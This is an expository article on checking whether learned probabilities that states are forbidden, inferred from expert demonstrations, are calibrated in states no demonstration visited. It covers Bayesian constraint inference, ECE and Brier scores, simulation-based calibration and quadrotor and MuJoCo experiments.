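# Testing whether learned constraint probabilities are right in states no demonstration reached

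## What demonstrations say about states the expert never visited

Constraint inference means trying to work out which rules an expert obeys by watching the expert act. Engineers can usually write down what a robot or driving system should achieve, but find it much harder to list everything it must avoid. Skilled drivers and operators already respect those limits, so if a program can recover them from recordings, a planner can apply them to tasks the expert never performed.

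Demonstrations cover only a small part of what a machine may encounter, so the planner will eventually consider a state that no expert visited. Some methods assign that state a probability of being forbidden, such as 0.2. Since nobody observed the state, anyone checking this probability has to know how the method produced it and decide what it would mean for it to be right.

### Rewards, constraints and demonstrations

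The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions in each state, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and an agent tries to maximize the total reward along it. A constraint forbids some states, actions or trajectories, whatever reward they bring. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On one road, the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and one car's engine cannot exceed 4 m/s². They count both limits as constraints. Some methods use softer limits, such as a cap on average cost, but in what follows "forbidden" means never allowed.

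A ban on a state and a large penalty for entering it can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert who always takes a path that earns 9 instead of a shorter one that earns 10. A ban on some state of the short path would explain this, but so would a penalty of 1.5, which lowers that path's value to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, an agent with the penalty takes the short path, while an agent with the ban still takes the longer one.

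Demonstrations are recorded trajectories of an expert who pursues the reward while obeying the constraint. The learner typically knows the reward and must infer the constraint from the demonstrations, but many constraints fit the same demonstrations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a forbidden row across the centre of a grid explains why the expert takes extra steps. Forbidden rows at the top and bottom fit the demonstrations too, because they hardly affect what the expert does.

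A Bayesian learner keeps all the candidates and weighs them. Write C for a possible constraint and D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / Σ P(D | C′) P(C′),

where the sum runs over every candidate C′. P(C) is the prior, the probability of each constraint before the learner sees any demonstration. P(D | C) is the demonstrator model, the assumed probability of the demonstrations if C is the real constraint. P(C | D) is the constraint posterior. Scobee and Sastry took a uniform prior and looked for the single best constraint. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the whole distribution instead, partly so that a planner could guard against several candidates at once.

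For the demonstrator model, Scobee and Sastry adopted the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues had used in 2008 to learn rewards. It gives a trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 if it does not.

R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all the trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how strongly the expert favours high-reward trajectories. When β is zero, the expert picks among allowed trajectories at random, and as β grows, the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry include β in the reward, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. The learner multiplies the probabilities of independent demonstrations.

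This expert sometimes fails to maximize reward but never violates the constraint. A demonstration with even one forbidden step would have probability zero, so every state on a demonstration is certainly allowed. The formula is exact only when actions have predictable results, but later variants allow for random ones.

What a planner wants is a number for each state. The forbiddenness probability of a state s is the total posterior probability of the constraints that forbid it:

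q(s) = Σ P(C | D), summed over every C that forbids s.

Statisticians call q(s) a marginal. The exact posterior rarely has a convenient form, so the usual approach, described in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to fit a simpler distribution and return its mean. The q(s) that a program prints may therefore differ from the one that Bayes' rule implies.

### A state avoided and a state ignored

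Suppose an expert travels from a start to a goal. A short route through state a gives 2 more reward than a detour. State b is on no useful route. Under the prior, a and b are each forbidden with probability 0.2, independently. The expert takes the detour.

If a is forbidden, the detour is the only way to go and the expert takes it with probability 1. If a is allowed, the short route has weight e^2 = 7.389 against the detour's weight of 1, so the expert takes the detour with probability 1/(1+e^2) = 0.119. Bayes' rule then gives

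q(a) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.119) = 0.677.

Three detours in a row would have probability 0.119 cubed if a were allowed, and they raise q(a) to 0.993. Whether b is allowed changes none of these probabilities, so it cancels out of the calculation and q(b) stays at 0.2 no matter how many detours the expert takes.

If the prior is correct, 200 of every 1,000 environments forbid a, and all 200 produce a detour. About 95 of the other 800 also produce one, because the expert sometimes picks the worse route. Of the 295 environments with a detour, 200 forbid a, which gives the probability of 0.677, and about 59 forbid b, which is one in five.

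Both numbers are correct frequencies, but 0.677 combines the prior with an observation, while 0.2 is only the prior. If the real rate for b had been 0.4, q(b) would have been wrong by 0.2, and no number of detours would have corrected it. The expert's avoidance of some unvisited states is evidence about them, but the demonstrations provide no information about others. A learner that treats all unvisited states alike can't tell which of its probabilities reflect evidence and which only repeat the prior.

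The boundary is gradual. It depends on what the expert would have gained by entering the state, as the route calculation shows when the reward of the route through a changes:

| Reward of the route through a, compared with the detour | Chance of a detour if a is allowed | q(a) after one detour | q(a) after three detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.677 | 0.993 |
| +1 | 0.269 | 0.482 | 0.928 |
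| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.221 | 0.268 |
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With enough data, even a poor route becomes informative. Eleven detours raise the probability in the −2 row to just above one half. The −10 row would need more than thirty thousand detours, which is more than any expert will provide.

Scobee and Sastry found such a case in their first experiment. Their agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one, moving in any of eight directions. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered several of the true constraints but missed a ban on the up-left diagonal move. An agent heading for the right-hand corner would almost never choose that move anyway, so they called its absence "unsurprising".

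Demonstrations can also fail to reveal a constraint for a less obvious reason, which is that another constraint already explains why people avoided that state. Their second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found only some of the obstacle's cells, because those cells already made the rest unlikely to be visited.

The same thing happens in the route example if the short route passes through two states, each with a prior probability of 0.2 of being forbidden. One detour raises each probability to 0.458 and three raise it to 0.554, but no number of detours raises it above 0.556. The expert's behaviour is strong evidence that at least one of the two states is forbidden, but it doesn't show which. If the learner then finds out that the first state is forbidden, the probability for the second drops back to 0.2, a dependence that the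 two marginals alone don't show.

For states like b, picking the single most likely constraint gives a very different answer from averaging over constraints. Under the maximum-entropy model, a constraint gains likelihood by ruling out trajectories that the expert might have taken and did not. Scobee and Sastry point out that, with no limit on the candidates, the most likely constraint forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. If b lies on a route worth 10 less than the detour, forbidding both a and b makes the detour about 1.00005 times as likely as forbidding a alone does. That small gain is enough for the most likely constraint to forbid b outright, although b had a 0.2 probability of being forbidden. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the fit improves too little. They found more false constraints with lower stopping thresholds and fewer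 with more demonstrations. But stopping early means that states the demonstrations give little evidence about are allowed by default. Neither forbidding nor allowing such states by default estimates how often they are really forbidden.

Recent methods rely heavily on forgone reward. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) fit a model of how the system moves, use it to generate trajectories near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treat those trajectories as evidence of forbidden behaviour. Chou and other colleagues reasoned the same way in 2018, inferring that a better route the expert passed up probably crosses a constraint. This reasoning is sound for state a if the learner has the reward right, but it gives no evidence about state b, because no better route goes there.

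A method can still fill the gap with outside knowledge. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk from the regions people avoid and from their detours, and adds a prior drawn from a language model's judgments about pairs of objects. In places like b, the risk estimate depends entirely on that kind of prior.

A drawback of testing state a is that q(a) depends on the learner's model of the expert. Suppose the learner assumes β is 1, but the expert is sloppier, with a β of 0.25. Such an expert takes the detour 38 per cent of the time even when a is allowed, so the correct q(a) after one detour is 0.398. The learner still computes 0.677. An error in q(a) could therefore come from a bad prior or a bad model of the expert, whereas an error in q(b) comes from the prior.

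### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the standard illustration: if a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70 per cent of them. For constraints the condition is

P(s is forbidden | q(s) = p) = p, for every value p that the learner states.

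One state can never confirm or refute this, because the state is either forbidden or it isn't. The tester needs many states, or many environments, and needs to know the ground-truth constraint in all of them. Here are ten made-up predictions, grouped by the probability the learner stated:

| Stated q(s) | Number of states | Number forbidden | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
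| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that points above the diagonal indicate under-prediction and points below it indicate over-prediction. All three points in this example lie above the diagonal, so the learner rates these states as safer than they are.

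The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The tester sorts n predictions into bins and computes

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |f_k − q_k|,

where n_k is the number of predictions in bin k, f_k the fraction of those states that are forbidden, and q_k their average stated probability. With one bin for each row of the table, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15.

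Two versions of ECE are in use, and the choice between them matters for constraints. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the one above, which compares the average prediction with the average outcome. The version that Pavlovic presents, common for image classifiers, measures only how often the label the model rates more likely is correct. A state with q(s) = 0.2 then counts as a prediction of "allowed" with confidence 0.8, and falls in the same bin as a state with q(s) = 0.8, which counts as a prediction of "forbidden". Suppose a learner has equal numbers of both, and the real frequencies of "forbidden" are 0.4 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. The predicted labels are right 60 per cent of the time in the first group and 100 per cent in the second, which averages to 0.8. The confidence version therefore gives an error of zero, although every stated probability of "forbidden" is too low by 0.2.

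The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five equal bins and gets an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into. Bins with few predictions are also noisy. If a perfectly calibrated learner rates five unrelated states at 0.1, at least one of them will be forbidden 41 per cent of the time, so the first row of the table above is very weak evidence of miscalibration.

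Calibration is also different from accuracy. Half of the ten states in the example are forbidden, so a learner that assigned 0.5 to every state would have an ECE of zero, better than the 0.15 of the learner in the table. But its probabilities would give a planner no reason to prefer one state to another. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that good agreement between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show that weather forecasts are useful. It also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities away from the middle of the range.

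His own score takes both into account. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared error,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (q_i − y_i)²,

where y_i is 1 if state i is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Lower is better. The learner in the table scores 0.175 and the one that always states 0.5 scores 0.25, so the order reverses.

If a state is forbidden with probability p and the learner states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* classifies calibration errors, which lack this kind of property, as improper scores because they ignore how well the predictions separate one case from another.

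*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) decomposes the score as a calibration term, minus a resolution term for how far the bins' observed frequencies spread around the base rate, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the base rate. For the ten states, that is 0.028 − 0.103 + 0.250 = 0.175. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution.

A learner can have a good Brier score and still be miscalibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the opposite belief among common misconceptions. For example, a learner that assigns a 0.8 probability of being forbidden to every forbidden state and 0.2 to every allowed state has an excellent Brier score of 0.04, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2.

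The Brier score and the ECE differ most in states without data. Brier scored ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, which is double the modern one, and forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. An error of a third in the base rate therefore adds only 0.01 to the modern score, whereas the ECE shows the full error of 0.1. In states like b, where every prediction is the prior, a tester who reports only the Brier score could easily miss a bad prior.

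Either number can mislead if the tester pools the wrong states. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises weather forecasters, warns that pooled samples can mask differences in performance between regimes. The problem is extreme in constraint inference because states on demonstrations are easy to rate. Suppose 70 of 100 states are on demonstrations and are correctly rated 0. The data give no information about the other 30, which are each rated 0.2 although 12 of them (40%) are forbidden. The ECE is 0.06 over all 100 states but 0.20 over the 30 that matter.

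### Why the two directions of error differ

A planner compares q(s) with a planning threshold and avoids any state where q(s) is higher. If the learner rates a forbidden state as safe, the planner may enter it. Rating an allowed state as forbidden makes the planner go around it and lose some reward.

Suppose that entering a forbidden state carries a penalty of 38 and that avoiding an allowed one loses 2, the value of the short route in the example. The expected loss is 38q from entering and 2(1 − q) from refusing, so the planner should enter only when q is below 2/40, or 0.05. It should therefore refuse b, where q is 0.2, even though four out of five such states are allowed.

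If the learner assigns a probability of 0.02 to a group of states where the real frequency is 0.20, the planner enters them and does worse than refusing by an average of 6 per state. If the learner assigns 0.20 and the real frequency is 0.02, the planner refuses and misses a gain of 1.2 per state. If the learner assigns 0.38 and the real frequency is 0.20, the planner correctly refuses, so the error does no harm. The ECE is 0.18 in all three cases.

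The forecasters' working group accepts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss has serious consequences, and notes that squared-error scores penalize this heavily. For constraints, the caution seems better placed in the planner's threshold, which already accounts for how bad each kind of error is. Two planners that weigh errors differently can then share one set of uninflated probabilities. If the learner inflates q(s) to be safe, each planner has to guess by how much.

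## The first view: test the posterior on constraints drawn from its own prior

A calibration test needs environments whose forbidden states are all known. Real sites seldom provide even one, but a simulation can provide as many as the tester wants. The tester draws a constraint C* from the learner's own prior and uses the learner's demonstrator model to generate demonstrations by an expert who obeys C*. The learner sees the demonstrations but not C*, and computes q(s) for every state. The tester compares these probabilities with C*, then repeats the process with a new constraint, perhaps thousands of times.

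A mathematical guarantee supports this kind of test. If the learner computes its posterior exactly, then among the undemonstrated states that it gives a probability q of being forbidden, a fraction q actually are, on average over the draws. A gap that persists over many draws therefore means that the program contains a mistake, whether or not the test environments were representative. The simulation also shows which undemonstrated states are forbidden, which real recordings cannot do.

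### Why an exact posterior passes

Take any state s and any probability p. Let y(s) be 1 if C* forbids s and 0 if it doesn't. Let A(D) be 1 if the demonstrations D never visit s and the learner gives it q(s) = p, and 0 otherwise. Then

E[A(D) y(s)] = E[A(D) P(C* forbids s | D)] = E[A(D) q(s)] = p E[A(D)].

The first step averages over constraints while holding the demonstrations fixed. Once D is fixed, A(D) is fixed too, so it comes outside the average. The second step holds because an exact learner's q(s) is the probability that C* forbids s given D. The third holds because A(D) is zero unless q(s) = p. Dividing by E[A(D)] gives

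P(s is forbidden | s is undemonstrated and q(s) = p) = p.

Adding the first equation over all states before dividing gives the same result for all the undemonstrated states together.

The proof works because the tester can tell from the demonstrations which states they miss, without knowing C*. The tester could also select states far from any demonstration, or states next to one, but can't use C* itself to make the selection. If the tester scored equal numbers of forbidden and allowed states, as people often do when testing classifiers, half of the states rated 0.2 would be forbidden even with a perfect learner.

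*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over draws from the prior, not for any single true value. Suppose the prior forbids an entire storage room with probability 0.2, and the room has 50 cells that no expert visits. Every cell gets probability 0.2, but in any one environment either all 50 are forbidden or none is. The fraction of forbidden cells is therefore 0 or 1 in each environment, and it comes to 0.2 only when averaged over many constraints drawn from the prior.

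*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard those events as independent. Cells in one room are not independent. A tester who draws 100 constraints has 5,000 predictions for the storage room but only 100 independent outcomes, so the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.04, not the 0.006 that 5,000 independent cells would give. Drawing more constraints improves such a test much more than adding cells to each environment.

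### From weather forecasting to software testing

The main idea comes from statistics. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day and learns the outcome the next day. He proved that if the forecasts follow from a single consistent set of probabilities, the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of days, as long as the tester decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. The same principle applies to selecting undemonstrated states.

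Dawid was troubled by his own theorem, which requires forecasters to rule out being miscalibrated however strong the evidence, although real forecasters often are miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) gave a concrete example in which the probability of rain always differs from the one the forecaster announces. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane noted that someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of none on even-numbered days is consistent. That person would discover the mistake within days, but a constraint learner's mistakes may never be detected, because there are no outcomes from states that nobody enters.

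The forecaster's certainty becomes useful when the tester controls how the data are generated. The *Simulation-Based Calibration* chapter of the guide to Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian models, describes inference as "calibrated by construction" if the data come from the model. So if a program is miscalibrated on data from its own model, it isn't computing the posterior. *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006) built a software test on this principle. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gave the test its present form and name.

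### Ranks for positions, reliability diagrams for states

Many constraints have continuous parameters, such as the position θ of a wall. For each simulated dataset, Cook and colleagues computed the posterior probability that a parameter lies below its true value. With exact inference, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But most programs return only a limited number of posterior samples, and *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the result holds only when the probabilities are computed exactly.

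Talts and colleagues therefore used ranks. Suppose the learner returns 99 independent posterior draws of the wall's position. The rank of the true position is the number of draws smaller than it, from 0 to 99. If the learner's posterior is correct, then given the demonstrations, the true position and the draws all come from the same distribution, so the true position is equally likely to have any rank. Over many simulations, each rank should occur about 1 per cent of the time.

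The shape of the histogram helps identify a fault. If the posterior is too narrow, the true position falls outside the draws too often and the histogram has a ∪ shape. A posterior that is too wide gives a ∩ shape. If high ranks are too common, the learner tends to place the wall too low.

Ranks work less well for a single state, which can only be allowed (0) or forbidden (1). Suppose a learner correctly gives a state a 0.2 probability of being forbidden, so that about 20 of 100 posterior draws forbid it. The rank is the number of draws below the true value. It is 0 if the state is allowed, with about 80 draws tied with the truth, and about 80 if the state is forbidden, with about 20 tied. Getting only these two ranks looks like a serious fault, even though the inference is exact.

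Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this by choosing at random among the tied positions, which makes the ranks uniform again for a correct posterior. The test can still find errors. If 40 per cent of the states rated 0.2 were forbidden, about 40 per cent of their ranks would lie above 80, instead of 20 per cent. But the random choice adds noise to each rank, and once the histogram combines states with many different ratings, it is hard to see which ratings are wrong. A reliability diagram plots the observed 0.4 against the predicted 0.2. It also uses the same number that the planner compares with its threshold, so it is the better choice for q(s).

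Both tools can fail to detect a learner that has learned nothing. Modrák and colleagues prove that a program which ignores the data and returns the prior passes every rank test that uses only the parameters. In the earlier route example, 200 of 1,000 environments forbid state a on the short route, so a learner that always answers 0.2 for a is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000. But a is forbidden in 68 per cent of the 295 environments where the expert took the detour and left a unvisited, so scoring the undemonstrated states separately reveals the fault.

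As a more general remedy, Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood, which depends on the data as well as the parameters. When they simulated a program that returned the prior, the ranks of the parameters looked fine, but those of the likelihood were visibly wrong after a handful of datasets. For constraints, the tester would rank P(D | C*) among the values of P(D | C) for constraints drawn from the learner's posterior.

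### A quadrotor and 500,000 trials

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) ran a large simulation of this type on a belief about constraints. They assume that the expert's trajectory is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions turn this into equations. The trajectory has to satisfy every constraint. Each inequality constraint has a multiplier, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the constraint holds the trajectory back. The multiplier must be zero where the trajectory doesn't touch the constraint. The effects of the constraints also have to balance the slope of the cost exactly.

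The learner then looks for every constraint that satisfies these conditions for the recorded demonstrations. In the main version of the method, the forbidden region is a union of boxes, and a parameter vector θ lists the positions of their sides. A solver finds the largest box of parameter values that all fit the demonstrations, removes it from the search and repeats until nothing is left. Chou and colleagues prove that, for unions of boxes, the search ends after a finite number of steps and covers the whole set of consistent constraints, F_θ.

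To turn this set into probabilities, they assume that the demonstrations are equally likely under every constraint in F_θ and impossible under any other. Bayes' rule then removes the inconsistent constraints from the prior and rescales the rest. Their main experiments use a uniform prior, so the belief is uniform over F_θ.

Some states can be riskier than others even under a uniform belief over constraints. Suppose the demonstrations show that the bottom of an obstacle is at height 1 but leave its top anywhere between 2 and 5. A state at height 3 is forbidden if the top is higher than 3, so q is 2/3. At height 4.5, q is 1/6.

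In the experiment, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. The learner had one demonstration from which to infer seven parameters, six for the obstacle and one for a limit on control effort. The demonstration left the obstacle's extent along one axis uncertain and the limit on squared control effort somewhere between 97.85 and 100. In the new task, the quadrotor started lower and had 30 time steps to reach the goal, too few to respect every possible constraint. The planner chose the plan most likely to be safe under its belief about the constraints. After each violation, it updated that belief and switched to another plan.

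The first plan was safe under 69.10 per cent of the constraints in the belief. The next four were safe under 54.90, 56.33, 73.91 and 98.00 per cent of the updated beliefs. Multiplying these figures gives a prediction for each number of violations. The chance of exactly one, for example, is (1 − 0.6910) × 0.5490, or 16.96 per cent. Chou and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of 500,000 trials:

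| Violations before reaching the goal | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.10% | 69.05% |
| 1 | 16.96% | 17.05% |
| 2 | 7.85% | 7.86% |
| 3 | 4.50% | 4.50% |
| 4 | 1.56% | 1.54% |

The largest gap is 0.09 percentage points, in the row for one violation. The standard error there is about 0.05 points, so chance could easily produce a gap that large.

Chou and colleagues also compared their planner, which averaged 0.54 violations per run, with two others. One sampled possible constraints and obeyed as many as it could, and it averaged 1.30. The other avoided only the states that were certainly forbidden, and it averaged 9.10. These averages show that planning with the belief helps when the belief is correct.

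The belief was correct by design, because Chou and colleagues drew the test constraints uniformly from F_θ. A plan that is safe under 69.10 per cent of the belief must therefore succeed in about 69.10 per cent of such draws if the program measured the volumes and updated the belief correctly. The close match is strong evidence that it did both, which is difficult in seven dimensions, but it is not evidence that real obstacles and payloads follow the belief's distribution.

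The match doesn't check the step from the demonstration to the belief either. If the solver had missed half of F_θ, the test constraints would have come from the other half and the columns would still have agreed. The proof that the search is complete partly protects against this error, but no such proof supports the assumption that the demonstrations are equally likely under every consistent constraint. Suppose one constraint leaves the expert a single locally optimal route, while another leaves two, and the expert chooses between them at random. The recorded route is then twice as likely under the first constraint. If the two constraints were equally probable beforehand, their posterior probabilities should be 2/3 and 1/3, but the method gives each 1/2. A test could detect this by drawing constraints from the original prior, generating new demonstrations for each and rerunning the whole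 inference.

Starting from the posterior can still be a good choice if the test includes a new round of inference. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) draws a parameter value from the posterior for the real data, simulates additional data from it, fits the model to both datasets together and ranks the drawn value in the new posterior. The quadrotor trials had part of this structure, since the planner updated its belief after each violation.

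The advantage is that the test concentrates on cases like the user's own. In one example, a model with 50 groups of five observations, 500 rounds of the ordinary test found no problem with either of two ways of programming the model. The new test found bias in the second program when run from one dataset and in the first program when run from another. The ordinary test missed these failures because it averaged over many datasets. The opposite happened with a model of hare and lynx populations, where the ordinary test indicated a problem that did not arise with the historical data.

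Someone with recordings from a single warehouse could use the same approach by drawing constraints that fit the recordings, simulating more demonstrations in that warehouse and checking the updated probabilities. This would cover the situations the planner is likely to face there, but it would still rely on the learner's assumptions without testing them.

### Which faults simulation can find

Simulation is well suited to finding sampling chains that have not mixed. A sampling chain moves step by step through the possible constraints and, if it runs long enough, visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. In the earlier example of a short route with two states, three detours raise the probability that each state is forbidden to 0.554. A chain that started with the first state forbidden and never reached the constraints that forbid only the second would give the first state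 a probability of 1 and the second 0.2. In simulations with three detours, each state is forbidden about 55 per cent of the time, so the first probability would be too high by 0.45 and the second too low by 0.35. Talts and colleagues found a less artificial case in a standard dataset on eight schools, where a sampler gave biased results because it could not properly explore small values of one parameter.

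Poor variational fits are another common problem. Variational methods replace the posterior with a distribution that is easier to compute. Talts and colleagues tested one on an ordinary linear regression with 10,000 simulated datasets and found that its slope estimates were strongly biased. Constraint learners that use variational methods run the same risk. For instance, a neural network might give a state a constraint probability of 0.6 when the prior is 0.2 and the demonstrations contain no information about that state. A reliability diagram for undemonstrated states would show this error.

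Some variational methods get each state's probability right but lose the correlations between states. After the three detours, each of the two states on the short route has a 44.6 per cent chance of being allowed, but the chance that both are allowed is 0.3 per cent. A program that treats the states as independent would multiply their probabilities and get about 20 per cent. Testing each state separately can't detect this error, because both individual probabilities are correct. Modrák and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two correlated parameters. Tests of each parameter passed, while tests of their sum, their product and the likelihood failed fairly quickly.

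The test also catches ordinary programming errors. In one example from Modrák and colleagues, which began as a question on a user forum, it showed that one of three versions of a program was biased. It did not identify the cause, which was an exponent that was off by one. They thought an informal check would probably have missed the bias because the results were only slightly wrong.

All of these faults arise between the learner's assumptions and its output. If the assumptions are wrong, the learner still passes, because the tester used the same assumptions to create the test. Talts and colleagues state that their method checks only the computation. The learner in the earlier example, which wrongly assumes β = 1, would pass because the simulated experts would also have β = 1. A learner would also pass if its prior didn't match the sites where the planner will work, or if the prior left out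 the kind of obstacle that is actually there. In another of Chou and colleagues' experiments, for example, the robot arm hit a box that their model did not include.

The limitation is worst for a state like b, which lies on no useful route. The correct posterior probability for b is the prior, and the tester uses that prior to decide whether b is forbidden. A learner that copies the prior will pass whether the prior is 0.2 or 0.9.

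## The second view: score predictions against labelled states and trajectories

A tester can choose the test constraint directly instead of drawing it from the learner's prior. The tester builds an environment, decides which states are forbidden, trains an expert to avoid them, and gives the learner only the expert's demonstrations. The tester then labels a set of test states or trajectories and compares the learner's probabilities with the labels. This can reveal that the prior is wrong about states like b, which simulations from that prior cannot do.

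Labels also let a tester compare methods that work in different ways. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues list eleven constraint-learning methods, including their own, and only five infer a distribution over constraints. A method that outputs a single constraint has no posterior to check by simulation, but a tester can still score its predictions against labels.

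Most researchers who use labels score the constraints a method finds, not the probabilities it assigns. Scobee and Sastry, for example, counted false constraints. They found that with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, their algorithm could match the expert's behaviour closely and still add many false constraints. Without the labels, the good fit to the demonstrations would have been misleading.

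Two papers on a method called MESC-IRL come closer to scoring probabilities. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) compare the predicted probability that a move is constrained with the true one, and count a false positive only when the prediction is too high by more than a tolerance. On 50 random grids, the 2022 paper reports almost no false positives at a tolerance of 0.2, even with few demonstrations. That tolerance is generous, because a learner could give every allowed move a 0.19 probability of being constrained and have no false positives, yet a planner with the earlier threshold of 0.05 would rule out all of those moves.

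### A network that outputs a distribution

Subramanian and colleagues also measured expected calibration error. Their method is meant to let a user choose a confidence level and get a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the real one.

φ(τ) is the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory τ, such as a car changing lanes, to be safe. If everybody applies the same exact rule, φ(τ) is either 0 or 1. The learner doesn't know φ(τ), so a neural network outputs a Beta distribution over its possible values, from 0 to 1. The distribution has two parameters, α₁ and α₂, which behave like counts of evidence. α₁ − 1 is the amount of evidence that the trajectory is feasible, meaning that it obeys the constraint, and α₂ − 1 is the amount of evidence that it is not. The network compares τ with each expert trajectory, and each comparison adds a fraction of a count to both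 amounts.

The user then chooses a confidence level λ, and the planner works with the 1 − λ quantile of the Beta distribution. This is the value that φ(τ) exceeds with probability λ. Two distributions with the same mean show the effect:

| α₁ and α₂ | Mean | Value used at 70% confidence | Value used at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

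Earlier methods gave the planner the mean, which is 0.80 in both rows even though the second row has about ten times as much evidence. The quantile is lower when evidence is scarce and approaches the mean as more accumulates.

To train the network, Subramanian and colleagues replace the maximum-entropy model's rule, which counts allowed trajectories as 1 and forbidden ones as 0, with this quantile. The program adjusts the network to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, trains a policy that obeys the current estimate, and repeats both steps. The network therefore learns from forgone reward, like the methods described earlier. This procedure doesn't force the network's probabilities to match real frequencies, which is a good reason to check whether they do.

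The measurement used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each environment had one simple constraint. For example, the half-cheetah, the ant and the walker could not move further back than x = −3, and the swimmer could not go beyond x = 0.5. The learner was given 150 expert trajectories in each environment and a confidence level of 70 per cent. For the test, Subramanian and colleagues simulated 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories and sorted the predictions into five equal-width bins. They computed the ECE at every training episode and did the same for VICRL, a variational method.

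Their method had a lower ECE than VICRL in four environments and a similar one in the fifth, a pendulum on a cart. They attribute the advantage to comparing directly with each expert trajectory, since VICRL approximates the posterior with no bound on the error. The paper reports these results as curves in an appendix, while its main experiments measure rewards and violation rates.

### What the 500 trajectories can show

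The result is direct evidence that one learner's probabilities were more accurate than another's on the same labelled trajectories. It is weaker evidence about q(s) in an undemonstrated state, because each prediction covers a whole trajectory. A half-cheetah trajectory can last 1,000 steps, and a single step behind x = −3 makes it infeasible. The label doesn't show which step made it infeasible, so a learner could predict the labels well and still be wrong about which states are constrained.

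The origin of the trajectories matters even more, and the paper doesn't describe it. Suppose the feasible ones came from a policy like the expert's, and the infeasible ones came from a policy that ignored the constraint and ran backwards. A network that measures resemblance to the demonstrations would easily separate the two groups. It would be likely to misjudge feasible trajectories that resemble no demonstration, but a test could contain very few of them. Subramanian and colleagues did not report these cases separately, so a low ECE could come mostly from trajectories close to the demonstrations.

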